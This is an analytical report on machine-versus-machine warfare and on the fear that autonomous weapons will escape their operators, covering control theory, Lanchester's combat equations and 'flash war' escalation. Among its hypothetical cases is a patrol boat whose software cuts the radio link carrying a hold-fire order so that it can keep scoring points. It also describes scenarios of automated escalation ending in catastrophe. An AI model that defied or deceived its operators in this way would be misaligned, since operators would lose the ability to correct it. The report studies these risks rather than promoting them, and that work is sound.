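# Machine-versus-machine warfare and the fear that autonomous weapons will turn on their makers

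## What the two claims say and where they came from

Machine-versus-machine warfare is combat in which uncrewed weapons do most of the fighting, largely against other uncrewed weapons. Military writers in the United States and China were forecasting it by the mid-2010s. A much older worry is that weapons able to act on their own will escape or attack the people who built them. The two claims need different evidence, though popular accounts often treat them as one.

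The machine-war claim is that in future wars between well-equipped forces, uncrewed systems will carry out most attacks, and much of what they destroy will also be uncrewed. It leaves open who makes the decisions. The loss-of-control claim is that a military system with enough autonomy can use force in a way its operators did not intend and cannot correct in time, in the worst case against its own side.

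Either claim can be true without the other. A soldier who flies an interceptor drone (an uncrewed aircraft built to destroy other uncrewed aircraft) into an enemy reconnaissance drone is fighting machine against machine, but he controls the engagement throughout. An automatic gun on a warship can fire at the wrong aircraft before anyone stops it, even in a war that sailors and pilots are otherwise fighting themselves. A tally of drones shot down by other drones is therefore not evidence for the fear of revolt, nor is an accident with an automatic gun evidence for the forecast of robot armies. Speed connects the two claims, because if machines fight each other faster than people can follow, a commander who wants to win has a reason to stop approving individual attacks, which makes mistakes harder to catch.

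### Autonomy and the human's place in the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons uses nearly the same wording. A remotely operated system is an uncrewed machine that a person steers and fires from a distance, such as a small quadcopter that a soldier guides by video into a parked truck. The Israeli Harpy is autonomous. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. Nobody approves that particular radar as a target. Many weapons fall between the two types. With terminal guidance, for example, a person chooses the target and software steers the weapon through the last part of its flight.

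The word "unmanned" hides this difference, since neither the quadcopter nor the Harpy has anyone aboard. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese military writing on artificial intelligence (AI), notes that "uninhabited" would be the better term, because people are still involved in command.

Military writers also describe autonomy by where the human stands relative to "the loop", the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting:

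- Human in the loop: a person must approve each attack. The crew of a large armed drone, who release every missile themselves, are in the loop.
- Human on the loop: the system attacks by itself and a person can only stop it. Sailors watching a ship's missile defences in automatic mode are on the loop.
- Human out of the loop: nobody has any part in the attack once the system is launched, as with the Harpy.

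These positions describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. A ship's crew can switch its defences from automatic mode to one that requires approval, and back again when many missiles arrive at once. A person on the loop also has less authority when there is less time to act, so a sailor who has real authority with two minutes to cancel a launch may have very little with three seconds.

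### What having control means

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that writing on the loss of control to AI often never defines control. They propose that it is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On their account four conditions must hold:

1. Whoever is in control can set goals, and can change them when circumstances change.
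2. A control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention works as intended.
3. The system has "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for enough capacity to counter the disturbances it meets. Speed is part of this. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater.
4. The goals of the parts are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

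Under this scheme, a stop button is a poor test of control over a weapon because it provides only a means of intervention. An officer who can halt a missile battery but cannot tell what it is tracking lacks the sensing half of the loop. An officer who sees everything too late lacks variety, because too few responses are still possible.

Two more of the paper's points apply to warfare. First, control is relative to a level. A delivery company can control its deliveries without steering any of its trucks, and a general can likewise lose control of one drone but keep control of the battle. Second, there is a trade-off between variety and alignment. A subordinate with more freedom to react can cope with more situations, but the rules that keep it aligned usually narrow what it can do. For example, a strict rule against firing near friendly troops will also spare some enemies. This trade-off is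 a large part of why armed forces find the question of autonomy difficult.

Chin and colleagues' definition of loss of control is too broad for this report in one respect. They count soldiers killed by an autonomous weapon as having lost control, because the dead cannot set goals, even when the weapon did exactly what its owners wanted. The claim discussed here is about owners losing control. The paper is a conceptual framework and does not estimate how often weapons fail.

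### Four kinds of loss of control

"Loss of control" can refer to four different events, and evidence for one is often weak or no evidence for the others. The military examples that follow are hypothetical.

**Error** means that the system misreads its situation or malfunctions. For example, an air-defence battery might mistake a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder for an incoming missile and fire before its crew has finished checking the radar track. Chin and colleagues cite a similar civilian case from 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, failed to classify her accurately or predict her path, and killed her. Accident investigations and system logs are the natural evidence for error. A long record of correct engagements in crowded, confusing conditions would be evidence against it, but years without an accident mean little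 if the weapon almost never fires.

**Takeover by an enemy** means that an opponent deceives or commandeers the system. For example, an enemy might broadcast false satellite-navigation signals that make an attack drone drift back over the troops who launched it, where it strikes the first vehicle that fits its target description. Captured equipment, signal recordings and successful attacks by friendly test teams would all be evidence of this danger. Ordinary jamming would not, at least where the drone simply crashes, because nobody has redirected it. A system that kept working as intended against skilled and persistent attackers would be evidence against the danger.

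In a **runaway interaction**, or "flash war" in much of the literature, automated systems on opposing sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Suppose two warships with automatic defences meet in a strait, and the software on one treats the other's radar signal as the start of an attack. Each response triggers another, and both ships are on fire before either captain has given an order. This can happen without a malfunction on either ship, just as a working microphone and loudspeaker can produce a howl when placed too close together. Proving that such an interaction had occurred would require time-stamped records from both sides, which rival navies are unlikely to share. Long periods of close contact between opposing automated systems without escalation would be evidence against the claim, provided the systems had been free to fire.

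**Acting against its own side** means that the system resists, deceives or harms its operators in pursuit of an objective. Suppose the software of an armed patrol boat earns points for each intruder it stops, and its operators order it to hold fire. It cuts the radio link that carries the order, because obeying would mean fewer points. A misspecified objective, meaning a goal or scoring rule that rewards behaviour its designers did not want, is enough to cause this without malice or consciousness.

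Error is easily mistaken for this last case because the victims may be the same. When a battery shoots down an aircraft of its own air force, the result is fratricide (a force killing its own or allied personnel by mistake), and the usual explanation is a wrong identification. A useful test is whether better information would have prevented the harm. It would have prevented the battery's error, but it would only have made the patrol boat better at evading its operators. Evidence that a system acted against its own side must therefore show resistance or deception in the service of a goal, and must rule out both malfunction and enemy interference. Trials in which a system had a reason and an opportunity to defy its operators but complied would count against the fear, though they count for less if the system can distinguish a trial from real use.

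### From Čapek to Wiener

The fear of revolt came first. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot", is about a factory that makes artificial workers out of living matter. Governments buy the robots as soldiers, and the robots eventually rise up and kill every human but one. They rebel because they have acquired something like a will of their own, after a scientist at the factory altered them to be more like people. The play gives no reason to expect a weapon to acquire such a will.

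Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) came closer to the modern form of the worry. In a war between the Soviet Union and the United Nations, the UN side releases "claws", small robots that hunt and kill soldiers. UN troops wear a metal tab at the wrist that keeps the claws away. The automatic factories that build the claws also redesign them without supervision, and later models pass for human beings and kill the soldiers of both armies. By the end, the different models are preparing weapons to use on one another. The story joins the two claims, and its safeguard fails for a reason engineers would recognise, which is that the tab suited the original machines but not the redesigned ones. As fiction, the story is evidence only of how early the idea was in circulation.

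The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was the first of these writers to give an argument. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the comforting view that machines can produce only what people put into them. Wiener's modest evidence was that programs that learned to play checkers could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and that their tactics were often unforeseen. From this he developed three reasons for concern.

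One problem was speed. Wiener argued that people might eventually understand any machine but still understand it too late, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. Being able to stop the machine does not solve this, because the operator may not know that it needs stopping. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are.

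His second reason, stated in 1960, was that a machine might be given a misspecified objective. He thought learning machines would probably one day control the button in a "push-button war". Their designers would have to train them on war games, because fighting enough real wars for them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed national survival.

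Wiener's third argument, about intelligent subordinates, used the example of slavery. He argued that an owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because a human slave has interests of his own before anyone gives him orders, and Wiener did not show that the same must be true of a machine. The arguments from speed and from goals do not need that assumption, and they have held up better.

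### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

Wiener was writing about control and said little about machines fighting each other. That forecast owes more to military writers, who mostly presented it as an opportunity. In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, quotes their definition of hyperwar as a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions. In a separate article, Husain and Allen say that hyperwar minimises human decision-making in the vast majority of the processes of war.

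Hyperwar is therefore a claim about how fast war will move and how much of it will be delegated to machines. It puts people on the loop or out of it, but it does not predict that the machines will disobey. The evidence for it was also thin at the time. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the hyperwar article as making its case through imagined scenes of future battle, and one of the article's two authors ran an AI company. Some in the US military were less enthusiastic. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from Marine Corps University, discusses the prospect of hyperwar alongside the Marine Corps' own doctrine, which holds that a military decision is more than a mathematical computation.

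A Chinese version had appeared a year earlier. Kania traces the idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the pace of combat, to a March 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. People would then keep ultimate authority but not take part in each decision. Intelligent machines would become the main fighters, while humans remained "planners, administrators, and commanders". This is almost purely the machine-war claim, with humans still in command.

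Also in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to Kania, the match prompted high-level seminars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and one Chinese commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is open to Wiener's objection, because Go has fixed rules, full information and an agreed score, and he worried that war has no agreed score.

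The American and Chinese forecasts are not independent findings. PLA researchers had followed the Pentagon's work on robotics and AI closely, and Kania judges that they took their concepts of human-machine teaming mainly from American writing. She also found no official PLA strategy for AI and no consensus among its thinkers. Her evidence on human control is mixed. The PLA might be readier than the US military to take people out of the loop, but its habit of centralising command could make its leaders reluctant to delegate to a machine at all.

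The idea did spread. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by the American research organisation CNA, draws on 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020 and describes a PLA concept of a future battlefield that AI and autonomy dominate. Such articles show what officers and academics expect, which differs from what their forces can do. Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) examined the hardware and found that the weapons marketed as "autonomous" built on China's existing uncrewed systems and missiles, and that their sophistication was hard to evaluate.

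## The argument that machines will do most of the fighting

Armies might end up in a machine war for ordinary reasons. Commanders want to lose fewer soldiers, react faster than a person can, keep their weapons working when the enemy jams the radio, and field more weapons than they have people to operate. Sparing soldiers requires only uncrewed weapons, which a person can still steer from a distance, but the other three aims are reasons to let the machine act alone.

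### From crewed weapons to autonomous ones

When an enemy shoots down a remotely operated drone, its owner loses money, but the pilot survives to fly another. A commander can therefore send it on flights that would be reckless with a crew aboard. A machine without a cockpit can also be smaller, cheaper and disposable. Uncrewed systems take over the most dangerous jobs first, and the other side begins to meet machines where it used to meet soldiers. A commentary from Stanford University's Hoover Institution observes that no officer will have to write a letter of condolence to a drone's parents. *Killer drones* (Sauer and Schornig, 2020) argues that such weapons appeal especially to democracies, but that relying on them may make democracies more war-prone in the long run.

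Speed matters most in defence. Suppose a ship's radar first picks up a missile when it is 15 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres per second. The crew has 50 seconds to identify it, decide and fire. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has an average of five seconds for each. Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have had air defences with an automatic mode for this situation. An attacker is likely to respond by firing more missiles at once, which pushes the defender to automate more.

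Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described this pressure on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He recalled Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors used machines that made faster but worse decisions. An army that distrusts automation may adopt it anyway because its rival has. The argument has limits, because software does little to make aircraft or trucks move faster. Scharre thinks an exchange of missiles would still take hours and a ground invasion days or weeks. People can take part in decisions on that timescale, but they fall behind in the last seconds of an engagement and in cyberattacks.

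A remotely operated drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands, usually by radio. An enemy can jam these signals so that the pilot loses the video or the drone loses its commands. With terminal guidance, the drone can still steer itself to a target the pilot has already chosen. If the enemy jams a wider area, the signal fails before the pilot has found a target, and the drone is useless unless it can also search for and choose one itself. Each step is a small change to an existing weapon, but the last one produces an autonomous weapon system.

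Armies can also avoid jamming by unspooling a fibre-optic cable behind the drone instead of using radio. *Drone Wars Endgame*, a forum post that imagines a duel between two fully autonomous drone armies, originally treated autonomy as the answer to jamming. In a December 2025 update, its author admitted surprise that so many drones still flew on fibre. Since the processor for an autonomous drone would still be expensive, the author asked, "why not use a human?" Power is also a problem. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article published by the US Army War College, notes that most drones leave image analysis to a computer on the ground because their batteries cannot support it for long. Such drones still need a link. Better chips and batteries would weaken this objection, but for now jamming gives armies a reason to buy cable as well as autonomy.

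The need to find and train pilots also limits how many drones an army can use. Scharre points out that if each drone needs its own operator, 10,000 drones in use need 10,000 people, however cheap the drones are. Larger aircraft need far more people each. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021) cites a figure of 210 personnel for a 24-hour orbit of four US Air Force Reapers, or more than 50 per aircraft, including pilots, sensor operators, intelligence analysts and lawyers. If one person could launch 100 small drones with a single instruction, 10,000 would need only 100 people. Software is expensive to write but almost free to copy, so an improvement in flying skill can reach every drone at once.

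Cost is much of the reason machines would fight each other. *Drone Wars Endgame* compares a missile at about $1 million with a drone at $100,000. A defender who keeps firing such missiles at such drones will run short of missiles or money, so it is often more affordable to send another cheap drone instead. Once both armies rely on uncrewed systems, each also has a reason to destroy the other's first.

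### Why numbers count for so much

Building huge fleets makes sense only if numbers win battles. Scharre's *Report Preview* (2014) noted that the rising cost of aircraft and other military platforms was shrinking fleets, and suggested that cheap uncrewed systems could make large forces possible again. The full report, Scharre's *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), added that cooperating swarms could be faster and better coordinated. The mathematics that analysts use to argue that numbers matter dates from the First World War, when Frederick Lanchester in Britain and M. Osipov in Russia independently wrote equations for the losses two forces inflict on each other.

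In Lanchester's square law, each side's losses are proportional to the other side's numbers. Let A and B be the numbers of machines on the two sides, and let α and β be the rates at which one machine on each side destroys enemies. Then:

- dA/dt = −βB
- dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes both right-hand sides −αβAB, so αA² − βB² stays the same throughout the battle. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. As *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) explains, an army facing twice its own numbers needs more than four times the enemy's effectiveness to win.

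Suppose 1,000 machines fight 700 that are each twice as effective. If a force's strength is the effectiveness of each machine times the square of their number, the larger force has a strength of 1,000², or 1,000,000, and the smaller has 2 × 700², or 980,000. The larger force wins, even though its machines are individually less effective. About 141 of them, the square root of the 20,000 difference, remain when the last of the 700 is destroyed.

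Cheap machines are attractive because a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Suppose an army can buy two machines, each half as effective, for the price of one good machine. Their combined strength is ½ × 2², or 2, compared with 1 for the good machine. By the same calculation, a machine at a third of the price is the better buy if it is more than a ninth as effective.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to robotic aircraft in a report of January 2026. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they calculated that 950 cheap drones would beat 300 autonomous jets that were nine times as lethal. Under the law, the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, and the jets' is 9 × 300², or 810,000, so about 300 drones would survive. The researchers treat nine to one, roughly the advantage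 of Germany's Me 262 jet over the American P-51 in 1945, as about the most that quality can achieve against a capable enemy. They also estimate that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. If that gap held here, the 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 of the jets, so the winning side would have spent a third less than the losing side.

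AI matters to this calculation because an aircraft without a pilot needs no life support or training flights, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. But one German jet is weak evidence for a ceiling on quality. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* is a "preliminary assessment", according to the MIT Security Studies Program's page on the paper.

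The law also makes a shortage of pilots look worse, because machines count in full only if they fight at the same time. Suppose the 1,000 machines are remotely operated and the army has 500 pilots, so it must attack in two waves. The opposing 700 destroy the first 500 and have about 604 left, then destroy the second 500 and have about 490 left. The army has enough machines to win, but it loses badly because it cannot fly them all at once. This is the clearest link between the operator shortage and the demand for autonomy.

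### How far to trust the law

Small changes to the same example reverse the result:

| Setting | Winner | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 against 700, square law | the 1,000 | 141 |
| 1,000 against 708, square law | the 708 | 36 |
| Two waves of 500 against 700, square law | the 700 | 490 |
| 1,000 against 700, linear law | the 700 | 200 |

The linear law is Lanchester's model for a series of one-on-one duels, in which a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes it as the model for ancient combat, and the square law as the model for modern forces that can aim and concentrate their fire. The linear law may still suit some drones better. A drone that explodes against its target is used up in destroying at most one thing, so a battle between two fleets of such drones may be more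 like a series of duels. Doubling a fleet's numbers would then only double its strength.

Davis raises a related objection. Lanchester assumed continuous fire, in which thousands of shells each do a little damage, whereas drones arrive in salvos, like missiles. The US naval officer Wayne Hughes, who wrote separate equations for salvos, found that a weaker but dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one by landing the first effective strike. Davis argues that troops within reach of enemy drones should spread out, and should concentrate only briefly, while they have suppressed those drones and are taking ground. Having many cheap weapons is still an advantage under this model. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, an army gets 13 hits for the price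 of one missile.

Historical battles give the square law little support. Analysts have applied Lanchester's equations to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the war in Ukraine, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), but applying a model does not confirm it. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted the equations to Kursk and the Ardennes in 2004, and none of the basic versions fitted well. Robert Helmbold, an analyst, compared battles since 1600 and found that the ratio of forces was a poor predictor of victory. One reason is that a real army never has all its troops in action at once. Records of losses are also scarce, so modellers commonly take their data from detailed simulations, which are themselves models, according to the 2019 Kursk study.

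Machines do not tire or run away, so they might follow the equations more closely than soldiers have, but there are no data yet to show this. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) says that the loss rates in its swarm model would have to be calibrated by experiment before the model could make predictions about real systems.

Simulations also suggest that quality has thresholds that simple counting misses. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), defenders whose weapons had too short a range faced a swarm that was in effect 10 to 100 times larger. A defence above the threshold might be cheap. The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018) recounts the writer Shmuel Shmuel's argument that computers able to fly a swarm can also affordably aim old-fashioned anti-aircraft guns. A gun that can destroy many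 drones in quick succession would undermine the case for mass. The law can show why numbers could matter, but it is a poor guide to who would win.

### What automation still needs from people

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that armies can answer these pressures by removing people. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* starts from the economic idea that when one good becomes cheaper, the goods used with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Lindsay argues that AI makes it easier to predict, or fill in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. This increases the need for good data and for judgement about which outcomes are worth having. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, can use a forecast for the chance of rain but must still judge how much they mind getting wet.

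Commercial AI works, Lindsay argues, because stable institutions supply good data and clear goals. Companies share technical standards, keep records and can usually agree on what they want. But wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies deceive, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay examines eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks suited to machine learning, and finds that combat complicates all of them, although armies do tolerate some error. One condition is that the task should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as the hyperwar writers expect, that condition will be harder to meet.

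His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's research programme for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because nobody could test the software realistically before it had to work. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and Parnas recalled helicopters carrying programmers to navy ships to fix it. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

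Lindsay concludes that AI will make military organisations "more reliant on people, not less", because they will need staff to gather data, repair systems and decide when not to use them. The Reaper figures fit this view, since software that replaced the pilots would not replace the analysts or the lawyers. According to ScienceBlog, RAND's researchers also expect senior officers to keep setting objectives while local units decide how to meet them, because each level knows things the other does not, and more computing power does not change this.

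This is a good argument against an army without people, but a weaker one against a front line with few people, which is all the machine-war claim requires. Lindsay accepts that automation can work where an organisation has made the problem narrow and stable, and shooting down a drone is one of the narrowest tasks in combat. The aim is clear, a miss is usually tolerable, and a long war supplies plenty of video for training. Davis quotes a Ukrainian developer who calls such footage "food for the AI". Scharre argues that an army already at war can test a system against the enemy it is fighting, but an army preparing in peacetime should expect its systems to do worse in combat than in trials.

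Lindsay was writing when ChatGPT was still new, and his claim that AI automates only prediction is the part of his argument that later progress could most easily undermine. Even if that claim is wrong, somebody still has to decide what a war is for.

Institutions can also be slow to change. Scharre cites the US Air Force, whose Reaper crews wear flight suits and sit in a kind of cockpit on the ground. The Army gives similar aircraft to enlisted operators and adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier. Largely because of such barriers, he expects small-scale swarms in perhaps 15 to 20 years and something close to hyperwar in 30 or 40.

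### Whether machine battles can decide a war

An army of machines could defeat another and still not win the war. After losing its last drone, the defeated side would still have people and cities to defend, and a government that had not surrendered. The other side would then have to offer terms, wait, or start attacking people.

Scharre therefore rejects the idea of bloodless battles between robot armies. He told 80,000 Hours that "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end." He also expects casualties because long-range links are hard to protect, so some of the people directing the machines will have to stay near the front. As a historical warning, he cites the Gatling gun, a forerunner of the machine gun. Its inventor hoped that a faster-firing weapon would put fewer soldiers on the battlefield, but machine guns helped cause the enormous casualties of the First World War. The analogy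 is imperfect, because those armies kept sending men forward and a future army might send machines. Ukraine is a better example. Scharre and many other analysts expected Russia to win quickly in 2022 because they judged by the hardware and underestimated morale, leadership and the will to fight.

*Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) explains why resolve, the willingness to bear pain, matters so much. In the bargaining theory of war, states often fight because they disagree about who would win and what losses each side would suffer, and they can reach a deal once the fighting has settled those questions. A battle between robots shows whose machines are better or more numerous, but it reveals little about resolve unless the machines are very expensive compared with what is at stake. Gartzke illustrates the reverse, a war that measures resolve but shows nothing about military strength, with a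 *Star Trek* episode in which two planets fight by computer simulation and send the people counted as dead to disintegration booths.

A side facing robots cannot tell whether its enemy uses them because they work best or because it fears losing people. Lindsay thinks that side may try to find out by attacking civilians, widening the war or dragging it out. Gartzke expects cheaper fighting to make conflict more frequent but less definitive, and to make combatants less reluctant to target civilians. He acknowledges that no war has been fought without human combatants, so these predictions come from theory.

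The Hoover Institution commentary makes the opposite forecast. It argues that robots are faster and hardier than people and feel no fear, so armies will soon pull people out of the fighting, drones will fight drones, and the side with the better code will win. It compares this with gunpowder, the nuclear bomb and other technologies that beat older ones. The comparison does not quite support the forecast, because those weapons decided wars by killing people or threatening to, and destroyed other weapons only as a means to that end.

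Human will may also matter less once machines do the fighting. Scharre cites a suggestion by Kenneth Payne, who wrote *I, Warbot*, that defenders have often benefited from caring more about their homeland, and that tireless drone swarms would help attackers by removing this advantage. Scharre finds the idea interesting but does not endorse it.

A more persuasive reply is that a side that has lost its machines can see that little stands between the enemy's machines and its own soldiers, power stations and cities. Gartzke himself notes that few wars run to a complete military decision, because the combatants see where the fighting is heading and make a deal. Scharre agrees that weaker countries generally give way when the difference in power is huge, although some fight on. If a machine battle exposed such a difference, the threat to people could end the war with few deaths.

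Whether a battle between machines can settle a war depends largely on what the winner wants. Gartzke distinguishes conquest, which takes something without the owner's consent, from coercion, which makes the owner hand it over. A mugger conquers if he knocks his victim out and empties his pockets, and coerces if he demands the wallet. A victorious fleet of machines might seize an uninhabited island or close a strait without anyone's agreement, so winning the battle could be enough. But imposing a new government on a hostile population requires its compliance, which people can keep refusing after losing all their drones.

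## The argument that machines fighting machines could escalate out of control

In a runaway interaction, or "flash war", automated weapons on opposing sides set each other off. The central fear is that the people who could stop the fighting may find out about it too late.

### How two working systems could start a battle

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) makes the argument most fully. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, both favour a ban on autonomous weapons. They describe a severe crisis in which two countries expect war and have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. If the software on either side detects signs of an attack, it has a fraction of a second to evade or shoot, and a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can shoot. A false sign could therefore cause a swarm to open fire, such as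 a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple fault.

Suppose country A has programmed its patrol drones to spread out whenever foreign drones come within two kilometres, so that one explosion cannot destroy several of them. Country B's programmers know that swarms often spread out just before they attack, so their software responds to the movement by switching on a targeting radar. Country A's software classes a targeting radar as the last step before a launch and fires at it. Country B's software detects the shots and fires back at the drones and the crewed ship that launched them. Each rule is defensible and each system has done what its designers wanted, but nobody had seen how the two sets of rules would interact.

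The risk of escalation would be hard to discover in advance. Armies keep their weapons' rules secret because an enemy who knew them could exploit them, so each side can rehearse only against its own guess about the other's software. Years of uneventful patrols would not rule out the risk either, because if both navies switch to more aggressive settings in a crisis, those settings interact for the first time when tension is highest. Altmann and Sauer add that nobody could work out every possible outcome of such an encounter beforehand.

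Meanwhile the duty officer on country A's ship has seen one alert, then several. She has to find out whether the alerts are real, who fired first and whether her own drones are still firing. Like Wiener's driver, who reacts after the car has hit the wall, she reaches the captain too late.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a version in which politics plays a larger part. Governments guard their borders with millions of drones and hand almost all control of them to AI. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten their defence policies and write the new "red lines" into the drones' software. One violation sets off an automatic counterattack, which crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and so on. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult in practice and look weak to their own voters. The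 scenario ends in a world war that kills almost everyone.

Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid and do not estimate how likely it is. The ending depends on their assumption that governments have delegated nearly everything. The political part is more plausible. A threat is more convincing if the person making it cannot easily take it back, so a leader may have a reason to leave out the override that would stop the fighting.

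Altmann and Sauer accept that this kind of escalation requires automated weapons on both sides, so it would not arise when a well-equipped army fights an enemy without them.

### A simple model of the loop

As an illustration, suppose side A answers any attack with *a* times the force it received and side B answers with *b* times, though nobody has measured these numbers for real weapons. If A opens with force F, B replies with *b*F and A responds with *ab*F. Each round trip multiplies A's force by *ab*, so after *n* round trips A is using (*ab*)ⁿF. The exchange grows if *ab* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1.

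| *a* | *b* | *ab* | A's force after 12 round trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 9.8 times the original |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 8.9 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.89 times |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.08 times |

Restraint by one side can be enough to end an exchange. But a side that always answers with less than it received can still be in a growing exchange if the other side's replies are large enough. If B answers with 1.1 times what it received, A has to keep its replies below about 0.91 times what it received for the exchange to shrink.

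The exchange can grow even if neither side is aggressive. Suppose both governments order exact proportionality, so that *a* and *b* should both be 1, but each side's sensors overestimate incoming fire by 10 per cent. Each side then answers with 1.1 times the real force and believes that the other is escalating. If the sensors underestimated by 10 per cent, the exchange would fade, but designers of warning systems usually worry more about missing an attack than about exaggerating one.

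Whether anyone can interrupt the exchange depends on how long a round trip takes, so policies that are manageable at human speed can become unmanageable at machine speed. With *a* and *b* both at 1.1, force grows tenfold in about 12 round trips. That growth takes about 24 seconds if software completes each round trip in two seconds. If officers approve the replies, the same growth takes an hour at five minutes per round trip and two hours at ten minutes, which is long enough for heads of government to telephone each other.

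### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

There is no public record of opposing weapons escalating in this way, so writers on flash war compare it to financial markets, as Scharre did in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Trading programs that react in microseconds have caused "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes. Regulators manage the danger with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Scharre warned that battlefields have nothing similar.

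The best-known crash happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. So when other traders bought and sold more, it sold more too, even though the price was falling.

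At first, other buyers and high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. But in 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none of them. It then reopened the market with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. Prices steadied at once. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the contract rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4 per cent, in the next three minutes. Altmann and Sauer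 credit circuit breakers set up by the authorities, but the pause that turned this market was the exchange's own mechanism.

Individual shares kept falling despite the pause, partly because falling prices had triggered automatic sell orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

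The crash is good evidence that automated systems following their rules can together produce a result nobody wanted, faster than people can respond. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders' trading pattern did not change when prices collapsed, so the crash did not require their programs to malfunction. The crash is weaker evidence for a spiral of retaliation, because one fund's very large sale overwhelmed the available buyers. The short-term traders who stand between buyers and sellers never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

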